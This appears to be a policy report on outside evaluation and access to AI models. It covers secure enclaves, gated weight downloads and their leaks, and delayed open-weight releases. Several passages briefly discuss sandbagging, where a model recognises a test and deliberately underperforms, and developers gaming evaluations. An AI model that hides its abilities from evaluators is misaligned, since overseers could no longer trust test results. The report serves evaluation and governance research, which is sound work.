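Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week in 2025.

After release, signatories must also let outside evaluators study the model version with the fewest safeguards and its chain of thought. For the virus test, that would help evaluators tell whether a model refused to answer or didn't know the answer.

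The code is unclear about how deep "appropriate" access must go. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least black-box access before release, with substantial information about safeguards. They think access to fine-tuning and token probabilities would match the current state of the art, and white-box access would go beyond it. A company could therefore reasonably claim to follow the code while withholding the access researchers need to test properly for sandbagging.

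## Can secure enclaves open closed weights to outside study?

Developers rarely give evaluators a copy of their weights, and evaluators have good reasons to keep their questions from developers. If evaluators run a test about growing viruses through an ordinary API, for example, every question goes to the developer's servers. If the developer sends them the weights instead, it can't take that copy back. Secure enclaves could let the two sides run the test together on a machine that neither can look inside.

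### Why evaluators also need secrecy

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say that most proposals for outside evaluation protect only the developer's secrets. By their definition, a privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs information the developer wants to hide, and it is mutual when the developer also needs information the evaluator wants to hide.

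A model's internals fall into the first overlap. Test questions can fall into the second, because the developer wants to be sure evaluators follow the agreed rules, and the obvious way to check is to watch what they send.

Evaluators have reason to object. Test questions can end up in a later model's training data, even by accident, and that model's score then reflects what it has memorised. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, since a good test about viruses might contain information that a government would classify.

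The third reason is that the developer could cheat. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering position, and to run their pollution controls properly only during the test. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

Some developers promise not to log an evaluator's requests, but the evaluator can't verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs.

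Secret tests also prevent outsiders from judging whether the questions were any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators instead. That would help, but readers would still have to take a score on trust.

Developers may also be more helpful if they know what an evaluator is trying to do. After one outside test of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can share more information and access without seeing the test, and that independence may be worth some lost efficiency.

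### How an enclave works

The manufacturer of an enclave-capable chip burns secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to produce a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave stops.

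An evaluator can use an attestation from the chip to check what the enclave will do with the virus questions, which encryption alone doesn't show. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the full set of hashes, and the evaluator compares them with the ones it expects. The evaluator also sends a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.

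A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does, so someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the hashes match. If the build is reproducible, anyone can repeat this check, and one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

This arrangement still requires some trust. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. Users also have to trust the chip's firmware, which is not public. Mistakes in the surrounding software can also weaken the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), based on the company's audit of an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features, warns developers never to trust data that the attestation doesn't cover.

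### An evaluation from start to finish

With small variations, the virus test would go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side can provide a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs or invented questions in the same format. The other side uses it to write and debug code.
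3. The developer submits code for running the model, and the evaluator submits code for asking and scoring the questions. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
4. Both sides check the attestation to make sure that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
5. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them. This might be the model's full answers or only the percentage it got right.
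7. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

The code in the third step can be a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network. The evaluator wouldn't know exactly how the model worked, but would know that the hidden code couldn't send the questions to anyone.

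Attestation can also stop a developer from passing an audit with one model and selling another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the enclave publishes the audit result and the model's hash in a public log. If the developer later serves customers from an enclave, the customers can check that the hash of the model they are using matches the one in the log.

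### The trials so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The trial brought the model and the questions together in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 chip.

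The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. The trial was useful mainly as a rehearsal of how two organisations could agree on a computation. It put only five questions to a small model from 2019, so it gives little indication of what a real evaluation would require.

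In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ran on a single H100, though Google calls it "frontier class". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

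| | 2024 trial | 2026 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with private weights |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| What the evaluator could see | The model's architecture and the results, but not the weights | The model's responses, but not the weights or all of Google's code |
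| What the developer could see | The evaluation code, but not the questions | Neither the prompts nor the responses |

The table shows the intended secrecy, but the evaluators' secrecy depended partly on Google, which made the model, ran the cloud service and operated the system that verified the attestation. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI could neither inspect it nor check it against an approved list. Google publishes the source code for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact build because it includes Google's private signing keys.

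AVERI accepted the set-up knowing about the uninspected code. That seems reasonable for a pilot, since Google would have received the questions through an ordinary API. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, and their report gives no scores for Gemini, so the trials are evidence only about the method.

In March 2026 the US government's CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop evaluations in which the model, the data or the test stays confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't name any AI developer that has agreed to take part.

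Enclaves make it harder for a developer to argue that outside study is too risky, but the developer can still refuse. Beers and Toner note that in every OpenMined deployment up to that point, the system's owner could reject any question a researcher proposed. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research.

### Speed and scale

Enclaves used to be slow because they ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's cloud. The model generated 1.84 tokens per second in an enclave, 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without one, and 202 on an AI chip with less compression. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about a tenth. It also doubled the cost, because Amazon's system required renting a larger machine.

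Newer AI chips can run enclaves themselves. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that this slows a large model by about 5–7% in normal use. Both work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, so they have an interest in the technology looking practical.

Secure enclaves slow a model more when researchers study its internals. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used Tinfoil's service to run GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The think tank attached vllm-lens, an AISI tool that copies the model's activations as each layer runs. With the tool attached, the enclave slowed the model by about a third.

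The extra delay comes from traffic between the computer's main processor and its AI chips. Normally the processor can start a whole recorded sequence of operations with one instruction per token. The tool has to intervene between operations, so the processor must issue them one at a time, and the enclave delays each exchange by encrypting it.

The tool itself caused about two-thirds of the total slowdown. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. Researchers who already accept the tool's delay would probably accept the extra delay from the enclave.

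GLM-5.1 fitted on eight chips, but the largest models need many machines, and every machine and connection would need protection. Even if all traffic is encrypted, its timing could reveal something about how the developer built the model. Trask and colleagues list large clusters as the next step for their method, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) names attestation in AI clusters as an area that may need research.

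### Unplanned questions and revealing answers

Enclaves suit fixed tests best, because both sides approve the code in advance. Research on a model's internals is usually less predictable. If a probe suggests that the model contains more information about viruses than its answers show, researchers will want to try a different layer, change some activations and run the test again. In the 2024 trial, preparation and review took almost 27 minutes, on top of the transfer and the run. At that rate, 20 small experiments would need about nine hours of preparation and review, with staff from both organisations present.

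Developers and outside researchers could approve a set of tools once, and the researchers could then combine them freely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a standard interface that would let evaluators measure a model's internals without seeing the weights. It says that the underlying hardware is ready but that developers still have to build and test the interface.

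Giving researchers more freedom also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each producing 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. The activations for one 1,000-token prompt would fill about 1.3 gigabytes, far too much for anyone at the developer to check by eye.

Researchers could train the probe inside the enclave and export only its accuracy score. Schnabl and colleagues go further and release a single overall result for each audit. That protects the weights well, but a score of 30% on the virus test wouldn't show whether the model had refused the other questions or got them wrong. Pour Demain's design instead limits and monitors what researchers can export, so the developer and the evaluator must agree in advance on how much detail is safe.

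An enclave also can't hide the questions from the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training its model to do badly, or behave safely, on them. The model could still recognise that a question about viruses is probably a test and deliberately underperform. Detecting this may require studying the model's internals, which is the kind of study enclaves currently handle least well.

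### Who can touch the machine?

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the latest protections from Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to prevent such attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Nvidia's attestation for AI chips was also affected because it relies on the same protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no fix and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

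An evaluation in a cloud data centre is partly protected from this weakness, because neither the evaluator nor an ordinary criminal can easily get to the machine, but the data centre's operator can. In the Gemini trials the operator was Google, so the weakness threatened AVERI's prompts much more than Google's weights. Google seems very unlikely to attack its own servers to read the prompts in a pilot study, but it would have more reason to if a bad result could delay a product.

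A neutral cloud company could host the enclave instead, though the developer would then have to trust that company's staff and buildings with its weights. Repeating an evaluation on chips from different manufacturers would make the result harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also makes a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the secrets.

Instead of using special hardware, the two sides could also give both the weights and the questions to an independent body they trust. Bucknall and colleagues consider this option but expect developers to resist giving up control.

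### Closed weights on a customer's own hardware

The same technology could let customers run a closed model themselves. The developer would send an encrypted copy of the weights and release the key only after the customer's machine attested that it was running the approved software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the weights would be decrypted only in the enclave's protected memory, where even the machine's administrators couldn't read them.

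The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, worked with the company Mithril Security on a small demonstration in which a model's owner lends it to a "borrower", who hosts it without seeing the weights. According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the owner can track how much the borrower uses the model and block further use with an off-switch. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a medical model that is tiny compared with a frontier system.

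The main attraction for a hospital or bank would be privacy, since its data would never leave its own machines. The developer could build filters into the sealed software that the customer couldn't remove, which isn't possible with open weights. The customer could fine-tune the model or examine its internals only if the approved software allowed it.

The customer also wouldn't get the permanence of open weights, because the developer could still end access. For an off-switch to work, the software must stop when it loses contact with the developer, or a customer could defeat the switch by unplugging the network cable. An internet failure or a government order to the developer could then shut down the hospital's model, much as the June directive shut down Fable.

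Monitoring would be weaker than with an API. The developer would have little chance of noticing slow or disguised misuse from a count of requests alone, but receiving every prompt would remove the privacy that made the arrangement attractive to the customer.

Physical attacks are also a much bigger problem in sealed deployment than in an evaluation, because the customer has the machine and unlimited time with it. One customer who extracted the weights could publish them. Sealed deployment on today's hardware is therefore too risky for a model with dangerous abilities, except perhaps in guarded data centres run by organisations the developer already trusts. A developer might accept the risk for an older model that rivals have already matched.

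Enclaves can still add protection on the developer's own servers, because an intruder would have to defeat the enclave as well as the developer's other defences. According to the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends using enclaves, where available, for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including governments. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's report.

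## Do gated weight downloads stay restricted?

A developer that wants outsiders to hold a model's weights but doesn't trust sealed hardware has to give out ordinary copies and choose recipients carefully. Gated downloads vary widely in strictness. Some developers review researchers' applications individually, and others send the weights to a few business partners under contract. The loosest gate is an online form that nearly anyone can complete, which does little more than record who accepted the licence.

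### OPT-175B: careful screening, little demand

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and approved researchers case by case. By 26 July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research labs. Staff checked every application by hand and gave priority to people who linked to earlier publications, had a research institution's email address and described their plans in detail.

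Meta's licence for OPT-175B covered only non-commercial research, banned military and surveillance uses, and let Meta end it at any time. But the full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022*, also permitted recipients to distribute the software for non-commercial research if they attached a copy of the licence. Recipients couldn't transfer their own licence, but they could apparently pass the model to people Meta had never screened.

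At least one person has uploaded OPT-175B's weights to Hugging Face. The undated upload, *OPT 175B NumPy*, contains the weights in a format that the uploader converted them to on their own hardware. It seems to have attracted little attention, probably because so few people could use the model. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes, and Meta's own set-up used 16 data-centre chips, according to its *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

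### LLaMA: public within a week

LLaMA was far more tempting. The smallest of its four versions had 7 billion weights and needed only about 14 gigabytes at the same precision. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LLaMA beat the much larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests.

Meta offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

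Meta sent takedown requests after users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that Meta still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and said Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had tried to stop the model from spreading, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment instead.

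The senators also accepted that full access allowed research that closed systems did not. Their evidence of actual harm from LLaMA was thin. They mentioned that people had used it to automate Tinder conversations, and that Stanford researchers had taken their chatbot, Alpaca, offline after it gave false and troubling answers.

Some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, and Meta said it remained committed to an open approach, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. By then it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023).

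Llama 2's weights were still gated, but only by a request form. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. Reviewing them the way Meta had reviewed OPT applications would have taken 12,500 hours at five minutes per request.

### Mistral: a leak from a handful of customers

The French company Mistral gave an early model to "a few selected customers", in the words of its chief executive, Arthur Mensch. On about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted the model on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mensch confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

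Mistral had quantised the leaked copy, storing its weights less precisely so that it would run on cheaper hardware. Another user soon converted it back to a standard format, which made it easier to fine-tune. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the leaked model matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most measures in early tests by users.

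Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file. Mensch left a comment there suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He could joke about the leak because Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 and already had better ones. A leak of its newest model would have harmed the company much more.

### The gates that held

These cases probably make gated downloads look less secure than they are, because leaks are more likely to be reported than successful restrictions. In 2019, OpenAI shared GPT-2 with a few research partners, and the Grover team emailed its largest model to researchers who asked. Neither model seems to have leaked before its developer published it. This is only weak evidence that gates work, since both lasted just a few months and a recipient could have passed a copy to a friend without anyone else finding out.

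Gated weights are less common among the leading models of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI let anyone download gpt-oss. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their restricted cybersecurity models on servers and did not give the weights even to approved users.

The best recent test of vetted downloads comes from UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and shares it, without names or addresses, with researchers whose projects it approves. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. Some repeatedly uploaded datasets to GitHub by accident, and UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices.

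In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank (2026) found three such listings and linked all of them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researcher said that somebody who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but it couldn't verify much of what the hospitals said, and its own monitoring had missed the listings.

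### How quickly the risk adds up

If each of *n* recipients independently leaks a model with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Recipients | Each leaks with probability 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 668, as with OPT-175B by July 2022 | 6% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that shares a model's weights widely needs extremely reliable recipients to avoid a leak. With 668 recipients, each would need less than a one in 13,000 chance of leaking the weights to keep the overall risk below 5%. Many of Meta's recipients were institutions. If ten people at each could copy the files, and each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, a leak would be almost certain.

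It is doubtful that recipients' chances of leaking are independent, because some models are much more tempting to leak than others. Suppose half of all gated models have no chance of being leaked, while each recipient of a model in the other half has a 0.2% chance of leaking it. The average chance per recipient is still 0.1%. With 1,000 recipients per model, the chance of a leak is zero in the first group and 86% in the second, or 43% overall. The simple formula overstates the average risk across models and understates the risk for a tempting model like LLaMA.

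If a developer gives the weights first to laboratories it knows and later to strangers, the later recipients will probably be riskier, so the danger may grow faster than the table shows. Recipients can also share a weakness, such as a flaw in the storage software they all use.

Leak rates are hard to estimate. If Mistral had ten early customers and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of any leak was only about 1%. Mistral may have been unlucky, and the public would never have heard of its early customers if none had leaked. UK Biobank's 80 takedown notices over more than a decade equal about 0.4% of the number of its researchers, although one person could account for several notices. Those uploads were also accidental, and a person posting a short script would not upload a 130-gigabyte model by accident.

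### Would a better gate help?

The simplest remedy is to share the weights with fewer recipients. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, cutting the number of recipients from 1,000 to 50 reduces the risk of a leak from 63% to 5%, but it also excludes 950 groups that might have done useful research. A limit of 50 would also be too small to cover Meta's 300 universities.

**Traceable copies.** A developer can mark each recipient's copy with tiny changes to the weights that barely affect how the model works. If a copy leaks, the developer can check it against its records to see whose copy it was. This might deter someone who expects consequences, but it can't undo the leak, and if the copy was stolen, the mark identifies the victim rather than the thief. A recipient who obtains two differently marked copies could also compare them to find and obscure the marks.

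Mistral's leaked model had a watermark. Mensch knew that the model came from a customer, but he didn't say whether he learned this from the watermark. UK Biobank's experience suggests that tracing can give confusing results. In one case, codes in a seller's screenshot matched one hospital's project, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller matched another hospital's.

Meta's OPT licence required recipients to compensate the company for losses if they broke the terms, which might worry a university's lawyers, but someone who downloads a leaked copy has not agreed to those terms. Contracts also need enforcement. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted UK Biobank's data after their agreements ended, even though UK Biobank had the right to audit them.

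**Verified-researcher channels.** In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want developers to match a model's openness to how safe they have shown it to be. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded agreed safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox, without access to the weights. Better tracing might later allow developers to release more capable models. Özcan and colleagues accept, however, that people can get around current tracing techniques and that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

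Their examples of how to run such a channel are UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American repository of biomedical data. Less than a year after they wrote, the UK Biobank listings showed how credentials can fail. The people reportedly responsible for two of the listings had never been vetted and used the accounts of colleagues who had been.

A more basic difficulty is that the verified channel would distribute copies of models too risky to publish, and those copies could not be recalled. Even if all of the hundreds of researchers were honest, one leak would undo the restriction. The channel makes more sense for models whose release would be undesirable but not disastrous, and the proposal's sandbox is better for anything more dangerous.

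**Remote use.** UK Biobank had already moved most research to its own online platform in 2024 and blocked direct downloads of the original data files. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether these exports contained people's records. UK Biobank believes this is how the sellers got the data out. Checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank plans to automate the checks.

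After the listings appeared, UK Biobank could cut off every researcher's access to the platform, and did so on the morning of 23 April, but it could only ask people with downloaded copies to delete them. Honest researchers lost access too, and some worried about missing thesis deadlines.

In *A message to our participants*, Collins also promised a strict limit on the size of exported files. This would probably work better for model weights than for health records, because a table of patients' diagnoses can look like an ordinary result, while a file of many gigabytes is hard to disguise. Someone could still smuggle the weights out in small pieces, so the host would have to track the total exported too. Enclaves could help protect the weights from the host.

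### What a gate still does after a leak

Legal restrictions on a model still apply after its weights leak. LLaMA's non-commercial licence remained an obstacle for companies that wanted to build products on it, and Stanford's researchers held back the weights of Alpaca, their fine-tuned version of LLaMA. Takedown requests also made copies a little harder for casual users to find.

Most people who respect these limits are not the ones a safety gate is meant to stop. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA's leak had left it "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly banned.

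A licence works much better for restricting commercial rivals than for preventing misuse. Llama 2's terms excluded products with 700 million or more monthly users, according to the newsletter Interconnects, and Fortune (2023) described the clause as a way to lock out rivals. A company that size can't easily hide which model it uses and has a lot to lose in court, while a spammer running a leaked copy at home has much less to fear from legal action by Meta.

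## What does delaying the release of weights achieve?

A developer that doesn't trust restrictions on who can get a model's weights can instead delay publishing them to everyone. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2. In most delayed open releases, the developer offers a model through an API first and publishes the weights once stronger models exist.

One argument for delaying release is that it gives defenders time to prepare for what the model can do while it stays on the developer's servers. Another is that other developers may have published equally capable models by the time the weights come out, in which case the release gives attackers almost nothing new.

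### Added risk

The second argument is about marginal risk, the extra harm expected from publishing the weights. Suppose attackers would cause 100 serious incidents a year with existing tools, and 102 if the developer published its old model. Even if they used that model in 30 of the 102, the marginal risk would be two incidents a year, because they would have carried out the other 28 with other tools.

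In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only offers abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But they warn that most current evaluations don't compare models systematically with those alternatives. Tse and Galeev work at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy that wrote release guidelines with the Chinese developer Z.ai.

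For an old model to add little risk, several things must be true:

- An open model already matches it on the dangerous task in question, as well as on average.
- The two are still equal after an attacker has fine-tuned both.
- The existing model is about as cheap and easy to run.
- The other developer didn't publish in response to this one's plans.

A closed model is a poor baseline for this comparison. If the only equally capable model is Claude Fable 5, attackers still have to get past Anthropic's classifiers and account checks. Publishing the weights of a similar model would let them avoid both.

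### Three kinds of delay

Elon Musk's company xAI, which became SpaceXAI in 2026, has come closest to a policy of publishing its retired models. In March 2024 it released Grok-1, which has 314 billion weights. The company, quoted by Teslarati, said this was the raw model from the end of its main training in October 2023, before any tuning for conversation. So the public didn't get the chatbot that customers had been using.

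In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year. He said Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The release excluded training code and data, and its licence included some terms against competitors.

Six months later, in February 2026, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). But *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that xAI had still not released the weights about a year after the original promise. By August 2026 the company was selling Grok 4.6, and a site that tracks xAI models lists Grok 3 as retired. Missing the date does not harm safety, but it shows that a developer can delay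 a release indefinitely, even after it has stopped offering the model.

In August 2025, OpenAI instead released a separate line of open models, gpt-oss, and kept its flagship models closed. There was no long period in which the public could use gpt-oss only through an API. The delay was in capability, because the models people could download were weaker than OpenAI's best. Before the release, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the open model for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with existing open and closed models. This was a direct attempt to measure marginal risk, and it tested the kind of model an attacker would make rather than the version OpenAI published.

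By the time a developer retires a flagship model, it has seen months of real requests, jailbreaks and abuse, a record that a new open model lacks. However, the developer may have relied on filters and account bans to make the model safe, which aren't released with the weights. It also can't easily remove what the model has learned. If it trains a separate line of open models instead, it can decide before training what to leave out of the data. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material from the training data one of the most durable defences, although someone can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

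Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, delayed the weights of its strongest model for just two weeks. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Trusted partners could use the model in the meantime, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a service that used it to scan code. Z.ai missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August.

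A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights.

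The marginal risk argument doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, because no open model had matched it. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). GLM-5.3 trailed both models at exploiting flaws, but it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, an exploitation test, compared with 24.4 for Z.ai's previous model. Two weeks was enough time for some testing and extra training, but far too little for the owners of vulnerable software to do much.

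### How far behind are open models?

Most estimates of the lag between open and closed models use the same basic method, though their results vary. Researchers take the best open model's score, find when a closed model first reached that score, and count the months between the two dates.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2's score on a general index, against the first closed model to reach it | 3.4 months |
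| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Scores on a different general index, averaged since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | A combined score for cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the shortest lag in the table, based on scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, matched the score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

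The cybersecurity figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is for GLM-5.3, which Epoch ranks as the best open model in that field. That figure seems inconsistent with Z.ai's CyberGym result, which put the model level with closed models released that summer. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and a combined score includes both.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how much an open model's measured lag behind the frontier depends on the test. AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on the 32-step network attack it had used to test Mythos Preview. On that test it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a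 lag of seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on those whose questions are public and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, more easily than for a private one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues, as summarised in *My bets on open models mid 2026*, that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

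The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Suppose an open developer publishes a model every three months, and each one is four months behind closed models at release. Closed models keep improving, so the lag grows to almost seven months by the day before the next release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found lags from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

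There is no clear overall trend. Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, which is too small a change to mean much. AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

The more useful number for defenders would be the time between a closed developer's first restricted use of an ability and its first appearance in open weights, because a comparison with public models leaves out the restricted period. AISI also cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

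### A twelve-month example

Suppose a developer builds a model with a new hacking ability and restricts access to it at month 0. Another company publishes an equally capable open model at month 6, and the first developer publishes its own weights at month 12.

For the first six months, the restriction forces attackers to jailbreak the model, steal an account or do without. From month 6 they can download the other company's model, so the restriction does little to stop this kind of attack, though it still denies honest users the weights. Publishing the weights at month 12 adds little risk, because an equivalent model has already been public for six months.

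The result changes with the lag. The last column in the table assumes that defenders start work at month 0 and need nine months to repair their software.

| Open match appears | Time the restriction protects | Effect of publishing at month 12 | Time attackers have before repairs finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 3 months | Little, since a match has been public for 9 months | 6 months |
| Month 6 | 6 months | Little, since a match has been public for 6 months | 3 months |
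| Month 9 | 9 months | Little, since a match has been public for 3 months | None |
| Month 15 | 12 months | Attackers get the ability 3 months sooner | None |

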